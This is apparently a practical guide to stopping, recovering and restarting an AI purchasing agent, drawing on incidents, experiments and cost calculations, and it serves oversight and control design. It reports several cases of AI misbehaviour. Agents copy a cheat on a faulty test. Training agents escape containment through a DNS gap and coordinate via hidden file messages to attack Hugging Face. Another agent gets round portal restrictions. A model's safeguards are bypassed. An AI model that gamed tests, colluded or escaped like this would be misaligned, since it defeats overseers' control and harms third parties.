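Perez argues that any arrangement for stopping a machine has to specify what people can stop, who may stop it, what evidence justifies a stop, and whose knowledge counts. These choices depend partly on how dangerous stopping is. Anyone may press the red button beside an escalator, because a halt is usually safe. An abrupt halt at a refinery can be dangerous, so US federal rules leave emergency shutdown to qualified operators. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, California gave every refinery employee the authority to recommend a shutdown and gave the operator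 in charge of the unit the authority to order one.

The purchasing agent is more like the escalator. A ten-minute hold delays about two orders, so the distributor can let any employee use the hold button. The other two buttons can leave more work to clear up, so only the four people named in the supervision plan should be able to use them.

| Question | Rule for the purchasing agent |
|---|---|
| What can people stop? | New orders and emails (hold); the agent and all its sub-agents (controlled stop or immediate cut) |
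| Who may stop it? | Any employee may use the hold; the owner, supervisor, deputy and IT technician on duty may use any button; nobody needs permission |
| On what evidence? | Hold: any reasonable suspicion. Controlled stop: a confirmed fault, or a hold that nobody can explain within ten minutes. Immediate cut: confidential data or money leaving the company |
| Whose knowledge counts? | Buyers, warehouse and accounts staff, and suppliers; the agent's own explanation is never enough to lift a hold |

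Warehouse staff may be the first to see that 100 pallets have arrived instead of 100 boxes, and a supplier may phone to ask about a duplicate order. The plan should give staff and suppliers a number to call.

The stop page still needs to check who is using it. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. The page should also confirm immediately that the hold has worked. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled carriage pulled the alarm and saw little or no response, and about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track. Similarly, a buyer who gets no response from the stop page might start revoking logins at random.

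Numeric triggers should be high enough that normal business rarely sets them off. The purchasing agent places 12 orders an hour on average. If orders arrive independently and at random, the number in an hour follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of more than 20 is about 1.2%. With ten-hour days, the plan's alert at more than 20 orders would give a false alarm about once every nine working days. An alert at more than 15 would give about three false alarms every two days. Normal business would almost never reach the limit of 30 that pauses the agent. Real orders tend to cluster, for example on Mondays, so the distributor should check these thresholds against its own order history.

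Hourly counts can miss a fault that builds up through small, reasonable-looking steps. Perez cites an experiment in which a monitor caught about 95% of violations by drifting agents, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. The distributor could similarly track measures over longer periods, such as each supplier's share of the week's orders.

The plan should also promise that nobody will face discipline or lose pay for stopping the agent in good faith, even if the agent was working properly. Orders delayed by a hold shouldn't count against a buyer's targets. A workable limit on this promise is the one in London's railway byelaws, which penalise only people who use an emergency system "without reasonable cause". The distributor can't rely on whistleblower law to protect its buyers, because the California and Connecticut laws that Perez describes protect safety staff who report a danger at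 developers of the most advanced models, not buyers who stop an agent.

### Calculating the cost of a slow stop

The cost of a repeating fault depends on three delays and on how quickly the agent does harm:

exposure = *h* × (*t*₁ + *t*₂ + *t*₃) + *w*

Here *h* is the harm per minute, *t*₁ is the time to detect the fault, *t*₂ is the time to decide to stop the agent, *t*₃ is the time to carry out the stop, and *w* is the cost of actions already under way. After a controlled stop of the purchasing agent, *w* is usually $500, the cost of the one order in progress.

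At 10 orders a minute and $500 an order, *h* is $5,000 a minute. Suppose staff take 12 minutes to notice the fault, 5 to decide and 3 to cut the agent off. The table leaves out *w* and assumes the plan's hourly and daily limits aren't working.

| Change | Detect | Decide | Carry out | Harm per minute | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 min | 5 min | 3 min | $5,000 | $100,000 |
| Faster switch, matching OpenAI's 35 seconds | 12 min | 5 min | 35 s | $5,000 | $87,900 |
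| No permission needed to stop | 12 min | 1 min | 3 min | $5,000 | $80,000 |
| Alert at the 21st order in an hour | 2 min | 5 min | 3 min | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| Cap of one order a minute | 12 min | 5 min | 3 min | $500 | $10,000 |

The faster switch saves about $12,000. Even an instant one would save only $15,000, because carrying out the stop takes 3 of the 20 minutes. Each minute saved is worth $5,000 at any stage, so the distributor should start with the longest delay, which is detection. The cap saves $90,000 because it reduces the cost of every minute, including those before anyone notices the problem.

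A cap can make a fault harder to notice. At one order a minute, the alert would go off after 20 minutes instead of two. If staff relied on the alert alone, they would need 28 minutes in all, and the fault would cost $14,000. With the hourly limit working as well, the agent would pause after 30 orders even if nobody noticed the fault. The cap also delays good orders that arrive together, but a batch of ten would go out in only about ten minutes.

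### Knight Capital, 2012

On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because a trading program sent faulty orders for about 45 minutes. The program was conventional software that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, investigated, and Knight settled without admitting or denying most of the SEC's findings.

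The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the fault to old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the function this code used to detect when an order was complete, and didn't retest the code afterwards. In July 2012, Knight installed new software that reused the setting that had once switched on the old code. A technician didn't install the new software on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

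When the market opened at 9.30 am, that server began filling customers' orders over and over. From 212 small orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it hadn't meant to sell.

Knight had several chances to limit the damage. From about 8.01 am, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. The unwanted trades collected in an account with a $2 million limit, which wasn't connected to anything that could block orders. At the average pace that morning, the account would have passed its limit in about a second. Knight's main risk monitor sent no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them already.

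Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened, so slow detection explains only part of the 45 minutes. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, and its technicians looked for the cause while the program kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old code there too.

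The distributor's rule should therefore be to stop first and diagnose afterwards. Aviation regulators did this in March 2019, when they grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of its second fatal crash, before anyone had established the cause.

Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The penalty was small compared with the trading loss, which averaged about $10 million a minute while the program ran.

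### How recorded AI incidents ended

Perez's finding that nothing stopped the system in roughly 80% of cases is based on the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. He used 80 of its 1,480 incidents to develop his categories. The two models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then independently classified the rest using the same written rules. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm.

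Of the 1,213 incidents he kept, 972 had no stop. A company that withdrew its product after the harm was complete didn't count as having stopped it. The other 241 incidents ended in these ways:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
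| A technical stop built into the system | 32 |

Built-in stops were the least common, at 13% of the total. In a more typical case, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016, within a day of its first racist posts.

Perez also asked what was missing in cases where a stop would have been possible but didn't exist. Across all systems, it was usually legal authority, but among agentic systems, the technical means were missing in 30 of 35 cases. Of those 30, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and one involved another kind of system. The remaining six involved software agents, which is too few to show what businesses like the distributor usually lack.

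In 80% of incidents the two models agreed on what, if anything, had stopped the system, and in 60% they agreed on whether a stop had been feasible. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement), so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.46 for what stopped the system and 0.32 for feasibility. Chance alone would produce about 63% agreement on what stopped the system, a high figure because most incidents had no stop.

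Perez settled some disagreements himself and others by rules he had set in advance. By default, he assumed that a stop had occurred. The opposite assumption would raise the 80% to about 86%. He also checked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed, and changed five.

The finding that most incidents had no stop is fairly secure for this database. The results for agentic systems are weaker because the models' ratings of autonomy agreed less often. The classification rules also affect the wider result about legal authority, since they automatically counted deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps.

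### Why people don't use a stop they have

In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, Perez found that a stop was available but nobody used it. Pilots also often continue when they should stop. An approach is "unstable" if, for example, the aircraft is coming in too fast or too high, and airline policy generally requires the crew to go around, meaning break off the landing and climb away. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* found that crews do this in only about 3% of unstable approaches. About 4% of all approaches are unstable, according to AIN (2017), an aviation news outlet. Of 10,000 approaches, about 400 would therefore be unstable, and crews would go around in about 12 of those and continue in the other 388.

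AIN reports that the study found both pilots' decisions and poor management oversight of go-arounds were to blame. Experience probably contributes too, because nearly all of those 388 flights land safely and each one makes the policy seem less necessary. The distributor's buyers could similarly come to see the triggers as less necessary when odd orders turn out to be fine. The owner should therefore review both the triggers nobody acted on and the stops people made each week.

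Bystanders can also overlook a stop button right beside them. In February 2026, an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, trapped a man by his clothing. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding people to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. One case can't prove that the campaign worked, but reminding staff where the hold button is takes little effort.

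People are also right to worry about false stops. The Flight Safety Foundation warns that a go-around has its own risks. Perez notes that the British train operator Greater Anglia recorded 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, an average of about 19 minutes per use.

The distributor can weigh the cost of a false hold, *F*, against the harm, *H*, that a real fault would do while staff investigated with the agent still running. A hold is worthwhile if the chance of a real fault is greater than *F* ÷ (*F* + *H*). Suppose a ten-minute hold costs $200 in staff time and late orders. Without a cap on orders, ten minutes of faulty orders would cost $50,000, so a buyer should press the button if the chance of a fault is above 0.4%. With orders capped at one a minute, *H* falls to $5,000 and the threshold rises to 3.8%. In both cases, a buyer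 who only suspects a fault should use the hold.

The sum would be different for an agent that does harm by stopping, such as the one cooling a food warehouse. It also doesn't account for people learning to ignore real alarms after repeated false ones. In 2014, control-room staff at DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, attributed high-pressure alarms to a familiar, long-standing problem. A toxic chemical was actually causing the alarms, and its release killed four workers. If an alert keeps going off for no good reason, the distributor should change the alert's threshold before staff learn to dismiss it.

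### Stopping one agent or all of them

If one agent goes wrong, others may have the same fault. Agents that depend on the same model update or price list can all fail for the same reason. They can also copy each other, as Vaid found in his experiments on cheating.

Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it and only a forbidden shortcut could pass. In one experiment, adding one accepted cheat to the shared record raised the share of agents that cheated from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna, the OpenAI model he used most, and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

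He also planted one persistent cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the work of six neighbours. On the first problem, 11% of the agents cheated in the round after the first cheat, and 30% did three rounds later. By then, stopping only the planted cheater would have left many other cheaters running.

Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating if they came early. When one teammate's cheat was visible but unlabelled, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two warnings. Once the record had labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% still cheated after a warning. A note saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%, which is still far too high to leave the agents running.

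The distributor should therefore hold every agent that could have read the faulty agent's work since the fault began. If one quote-collecting sub-agent invents a price, the distributor should hold all five sub-agents and the orchestrator. The customer service agent can continue if it has no access to their record and doesn't share the cause of the fault. If nobody can tell within a few minutes which agents are affected, the distributor should hold all its agents.

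Once staff confirm the fault, they should end the affected agents' sessions, because releasing the hold would resume the same conversations. In one test, cheating largely stopped carrying over to new problems when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. The fresh agent cheated 39% of the time if the first agent had seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% if it hadn't.

These experiments covered only programming tasks with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. All 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule on their second problem, so the cheating didn't always last. The results justify a wide hold while staff investigate, but they aren't enough to predict how many purchasing agents would copy a fault.

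### Running and scoring a shutdown drill

The 12, 5 and 3 minutes above are guesses until the distributor measures them. Few organisations regularly test a documented shutdown process, according to the ISACA (2026) poll.

A careless drill can cause its own incident. In October 2011, Knight ran a weekend test of its disaster recovery, and one trading desk's system was still using the test data when the market opened on Monday. According to the SEC, this cost Knight nearly $7.5 million. The distributor's drill should run in this order:

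1. **Prepare a safe target.** The distributor adds an invented supplier to the ordering system, with a mailbox that it controls itself. Software blocks the agent from contacting any real supplier during the drill.
2. **Start the fault.** A technician sets the recorded stock of an invented product so that it never rises, and the agent keeps reordering it. The supervisor on duty doesn't know about the drill, but the managing director does, and a second technician is ready to end it.
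3. **Record four times.** These are when the agent sends the first wrong order, when someone notices, when someone presses the button and when the last wrong order goes out. The last time should come from the ordering system's log, because the stop page may report success while a sub-agent is still working.
4. **Look for leftovers.** Staff check for activity under the agent's identity until the next morning, in case a scheduled job restarts it overnight.
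5. **Clean up.** One person removes the test data and another confirms that it has gone.

The distributor should turn off the hourly limit and any cap for the invented supplier, so that people have a fault to notice. It can test those limits separately. The table shows how it might score a first drill, with invented results.

| Measure | Target | First drill |
|---|---|---|
| First wrong order to someone noticing | 3 minutes | 12 minutes |
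| Noticing to pressing the button | 1 minute | 5 minutes |
| Pressing the button to the last wrong order | 30 seconds | 3 minutes |
| Activity by the next morning | None | One sub-agent sent four emails |
| Pending register entries explained within an hour | All | Three of four |
| Test data left behind | None | None |

At $5,000 a minute, meeting the targets would limit the cost of a real fault to $22,500, plus the cost of any actions already under way. If the distributor can't afford that, it needs lower order limits or tighter targets. The four emails count as a failure even if all three times improve, because they show that the stop missed a sub-agent.

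Later drills should vary the conditions. The deputy might be in charge, the stop page might be down, or the agent might be doing something unusual but correct. In that last case, a quick hold followed by a release is a good result, and the drill also tests whether managers keep their promise not to blame anyone. Only an unannounced drill can measure how long people take to notice the fault, though an announced one can still measure how long the stop takes to work.

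Passing a few drills doesn't prove the stop is reliable. Ten passes in a row would take two and a half years of quarterly drills, and are reasonably consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%. The distributor can test the automated parts much more often. Each morning before the agent starts, software could set the stop flag, send a test order and check that the gateway refuses it. After 60 mornings without a failure, the distributor could be reasonably confident that this part of the stop fails less than 5% of the time.

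## Recovering and restarting after a stop

After a stop, staff have to find out what the agent did, undo what they can, keep the business supplied and decide whether the agent may run again. Some of these jobs have deadlines of an hour or less, and doing them in the wrong order can destroy evidence or cancel good orders.

Suppose an update to the distributor's stock system on Monday morning hides goods that are on their way. The purchasing agent sees low stock and reorders goods it bought the day before. The duplicate alert doesn't go off because it compares only orders from the same day. On Wednesday a supplier phones to ask about a repeat order, and the supervisor stops the agent at 2.20 pm. By then it has placed 60 unneeded orders worth $30,000.

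| Step | Who | What they do on Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm that everything has stopped | IT technician | Checks for orders, emails and scheduled jobs under the agent's identity |
| 2. Preserve the evidence | IT technician | Copies the logs, the commitment register and the agent's working memory |
| 3. List what the agent did | Supervisor | Finds the 60 repeats among about 380 orders |
| 4. Reverse or compensate | Buyers | Cancel the newest orders first |
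| 5. Settle open commitments | Buyers | Ask suppliers to cancel, or accept the goods |
| 6. Notify those affected | Owner | Tells the warehouse, accounts staff and any customers facing delays |
| 7. Find the cause | Technician and a buyer | Trace the repeats to the stock system |
| 8. Set conditions for a restart | Managing director | Writes them down and checks the evidence for each |

Some steps can overlap. The technician can look for the cause while the buyers are on the phone, for example.

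### Preserving the evidence

The technician should confirm the stop in the systems the agent acted on, since the stop page may miss something. A list of every running copy of the agent makes this much quicker. OpenAI keeps such a list for its research jobs in Control Room.

An agent's working memory is the text in its prompt, plus any notes it has saved to read later. This memory shows what information the model had when it chose an action, which an activity log may not show. A forced stop can erase the memory, so the software should save each prompt outside the agent as the agent works. Compaction, which shortens the conversation, removed Yue's instruction to wait, so the software should also save the full conversation before each compaction.

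The technician also needs to save the model's version, the agent's instructions and permissions, and the stock figures as they stood. If someone repairs the stock system first, nobody can see the false shortage that misled the agent. The copies should be read-only, with automatic deletion turned off. The model's provider may also have records, but not for long. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) mentions a 30-day retention period for customer data from its Fable 5 model.

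Evidence can turn up in unexpected places. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. 日本時事新聞 reports that agents meant to work separately had left each other messages as files in an internal software package service. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, and according to Perez, OpenAI took four days to trace it to its own agents.

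### Cancelling, returning and accepting orders

Rollback means restoring a system to an earlier state. It can't recall an order already sent to a supplier, and it can cause new errors inside the company. If the technician restored Sunday's copy of the ordering system, the distributor would lose its record of about 320 good orders along with the repeated ones. PocketOS had a similar problem with its newer customers.

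A compensating action leaves the original record in place and offsets it, for example with a cancellation, refund or return. The right action depends on how far each order has progressed.

| State of the order | Orders | Value | What the distributor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than an hour old | 4 | $2,000 | Cancels it in its own system |
| Sent, but not confirmed | 2 | $1,000 | Asks whether it arrived, and withdraws it if the supplier hasn't accepted |
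| Accepted, not yet dispatched | 42 | $21,000 | Asks the supplier to cancel, and offers a fee if necessary |
| On its way | 8 | $4,000 | Accepts the goods, then keeps or returns them |
| Made to order, work begun | 4 | $2,000 | Accepts and pays |

The four newest orders come first because the distributor will soon lose the right to cancel them on its own. Copying the register takes a minute or two, so it needn't delay the cancellations. The 42 accepted orders come next because each becomes harder to cancel once the supplier loads it onto a lorry.

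A buyer should call each supplier once about all its affected orders. If the remaining 56 orders involve 14 suppliers and each call takes ten minutes, two buyers can finish in 70 minutes. They should follow up by email with the order numbers, because each repeat looks exactly like a good order and a supplier who hears only "cancel the 40 boxes" might cancel the wrong one or both. The buyers should also check whether anyone has promised the extra stock to a customer.

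Returning the eight orders in transit would cost $50 each, or $400 in total. For paper and other goods that sell steadily, it is probably cheaper to keep them and skip the next order. The distributor should pay for the made-to-order goods, because the orders looked ordinary and the suppliers have already spent money on them. It also needs to decide whether to honour any promise about future purchases, renegotiate it, or withdraw it before the supplier relies on it.

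### Telling the people affected

The owner should warn people without waiting for a full explanation. A first message can describe what happened, what the recipient needs to do and who to call. The warehouse needs a list of deliveries to set aside, and accounts staff need to hold the matching invoices. If the agent has leaked personal data, EU law generally requires the organisation to tell the regulator within 72 hours of finding out, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

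OpenAI informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Some of these warnings came late. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) describes an agent that got round restrictions on an Australian government statistics portal in June, but the authorities heard about it only in September. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed individual patient records, but the delay cut about three months from the time the authorities had to check for themselves.

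### Buying without the agent

If an order takes six minutes by hand, the usual 120 orders a day take 12 hours. Two buyers working seven hours each would have only two hours left between them, which is less than they need for the first day's calls to suppliers. They should order only what will run out within a week, and combine each supplier's goods into one order. If this cuts the list to 40 orders, the orders will take four hours.

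The buyers need a written procedure that lists suppliers' phone numbers, reorder levels and the last price paid for each product. They also need logins that still work after the technician has revoked the agent's. In this case they would also have to check the commitment register or count the shelves, because a buyer who trusted the stock system would see the same false shortage and reorder the same goods.

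Buyers who place a few orders by hand every week should still know how to do it. The distributor can check by working without the agent for one morning each quarter, which would also reveal any expired passwords or missing phone numbers.

A second model supplier helps if the first has an outage, but it wouldn't have helped on Wednesday, because another model given the same stock figures would probably have made the same mistake. A person should therefore make the switch between suppliers, after checking why the agent stopped. The supervision plan's rules for a change of model also apply to the backup model.

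### The June 2026 withdrawal of two Claude models

On Friday 12 June 2026, at 5.21 pm Eastern time, Anthropic received a US export-control order that led it to withdraw two models from all users. That Tuesday, it had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Its other models stayed available.

The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and said other public models could find the same flaws. It apologised to customers but couldn't say when the model would return.

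Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a return in stages:

1. **26 June:** the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. They operate and defend critical infrastructure, according to DW.
2. **30 June:** the government lifted the export controls on both models.
3. **1 July:** Fable 5 returned worldwide on Anthropic's own services.
4. **Later:** access through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services was to follow as quickly as possible.

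An organisation whose agent ran only on Fable 5 lost the agent for 12 working days. For the distributor, that would have meant placing 1,440 orders by hand or with another model. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports frustration across both sectors. The model had been public for only three days, so few organisations can have come to depend on it heavily. Losing a model they had built their work around for a year would be much worse.

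Anthropic also changed the service slightly before relaunching it, by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests than before. When it blocks a request, the user gets a notice and the request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

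Zheng (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway*, advises developers to set up fallback models so that requests blocked by a classifier still get an answer. This keeps an agent running, but two models may handle different steps of one task. A purchasing agent would probably trigger the classifier less often than a coding agent, but the deployer should log which model handled each step in both cases. The deployer should also test the service once it returns, before restoring the agent's old permissions.

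*Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (McEachran, 2026) argues that organisations need a plan for a provider's shutdown. In June, another Anthropic model would have been enough as a backup. A wider order could cover all of one company's models, so a model from a second company is a safer backup. However, two American companies answer to the same government, and Perez notes that OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request that summer. A model running on the deployer's own computers would be harder for anyone else to withdraw, but the deployer would have to maintain it.

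### Finding the cause

The first explanation of an incident is often incomplete. Early accounts of the Hugging Face break-in described a single system that strayed while pursuing its test objective. About five weeks later, METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, reported that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. A fix based on the early accounts could have left the agents' message board in place.

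The distributor needs to explain why the agent placed bad orders, why its controls let them through, and why nobody noticed for two and a half days. The update to the stock system explains only why the agent placed the orders. The ordering software never checked whether the same goods were already on order, and the duplicate alert covered only a single day. If the distributor repairs only the stock system, it will still be exposed to the next fault of this kind.

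The technician can check the explanation by replaying the saved prompts in a test copy, first with the false stock figures and then with the correct ones. If the agent reorders goods only with the false figures, the explanation is probably right. The technician needs to run each version several times, because a model can respond differently to the same prompt.

### OpenAI's pause, 20 September to 1 October 2026

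OpenAI restarted work under new conditions after an agent in training reached the internet on 20 September. The agent was supposed to identify a person from clues in a blog post, using a stored copy of the web. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the search tool returned irrelevant results, so the agent tried unsuccessfully to reach other search engines. It then found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates web names into addresses, and used the gap to contact a public chatbot.

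Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run went on for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It set two conditions for ending the pause, which were to confirm that it had closed the gap and to do more red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to break its own defences. Before resuming on 1 October, it made several changes:

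- **Network blocks.** It added blocks in two independent layers, so that one faulty filter would no longer be enough to let an agent out.
- **Attacks by its own agents.** It had AI agents try to escape their environments, reach forbidden services and contact agents they were meant to be isolated from. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that they found unknown vulnerabilities and poor settings, and that OpenAI fixed the flaws.
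- **A new training run.** It decided not to resume training the model involved, even though the training had correctly penalised the behaviour. It planned to start again with further improvements.

All reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for its most advanced models now uses stored web content, and continuous security testing is one of the criteria for approving new training.

The two conditions were specific enough to check, and OpenAI published them before it restarted. But neither covered the automatic shutdown, whose failure had let the run continue for hours. A deployer should require proof both that the original fault is fixed and that the shutdown works. Weaknesses also remained after the restart. Three weeks later, on 22 October, METR and Redwood reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems.

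### Approving the restart

Anyone at the distributor may put the agent on hold without permission, but a restart after a fault should need two people. The owner, Helen Marsh, proposes it and the managing director approves it. Marsh knows the orders best, but her buyers are doing the agent's work, so she has a strong reason to want it back. The technician should be able to refuse the restart if the evidence is missing.

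| Condition | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The stock system shows goods in transit | A buyer compares 20 products with suppliers' confirmations |
| The ordering system holds repeat orders for approval | It holds ten test repeats |
| The duplicate alert covers every open order | It catches repeats placed on different days |
| The agent no longer makes the mistake | Replays of Monday to Wednesday produce no unneeded orders |
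| The stop still works | A test order fails after the technician sets the stop flag |
| Nothing from the incident lacks an owner | Every affected entry in the register names a person and a next step |

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured documentation of the evidence that the work is safe enough before continuing this kind of training. For the distributor, the completed table and two signatures would be enough.

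OpenAI's decisions can go to an internal safety advisory group, and a board committee oversees them. Both bodies belong to OpenAI or its parent foundation, which is a weakness when the company also loses money by waiting. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI describes its pause as a competitive disadvantage and argues that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind its rivals. The outside evaluators' later findings are a good reason to let someone with no stake in the restart examine the evidence. The distributor could ask its auditor or another company's IT manager to do this.

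A rough calculation can show whether the pressure to resume is justified. Twelve hours of manual buying a day, at $30 an hour, costs $360. If a repeat of the fault would cost $6,000 in fees, unwanted stock and staff time, another day's investigation is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of a repeat by more than 6 percentage points. It could easily do that on the first day, when nobody knows the cause, but may not after a week of replays with no new findings. The calculation leaves out empty shelves and annoyed suppliers, which could favour either choice.

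The distributor can restart the agent in stages. When OpenAI restarted work after an earlier pause in August, it moved safety research to the improved environments first and kept many other jobs paused, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. The purchasing agent could resume price comparisons on the first day, since a mistake there wouldn't commit the distributor to anything. It could then propose orders for a buyer to approve, and return to placing small orders alone once it meets all the conditions.

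If the cause is still unknown, the agent can only propose orders. Reviewing 120 proposals takes six hours a day, half the time manual buying takes. But the buyer would need to see each product's open orders next to the proposal, because each of Wednesday's 60 repeat orders looked normal on its own.
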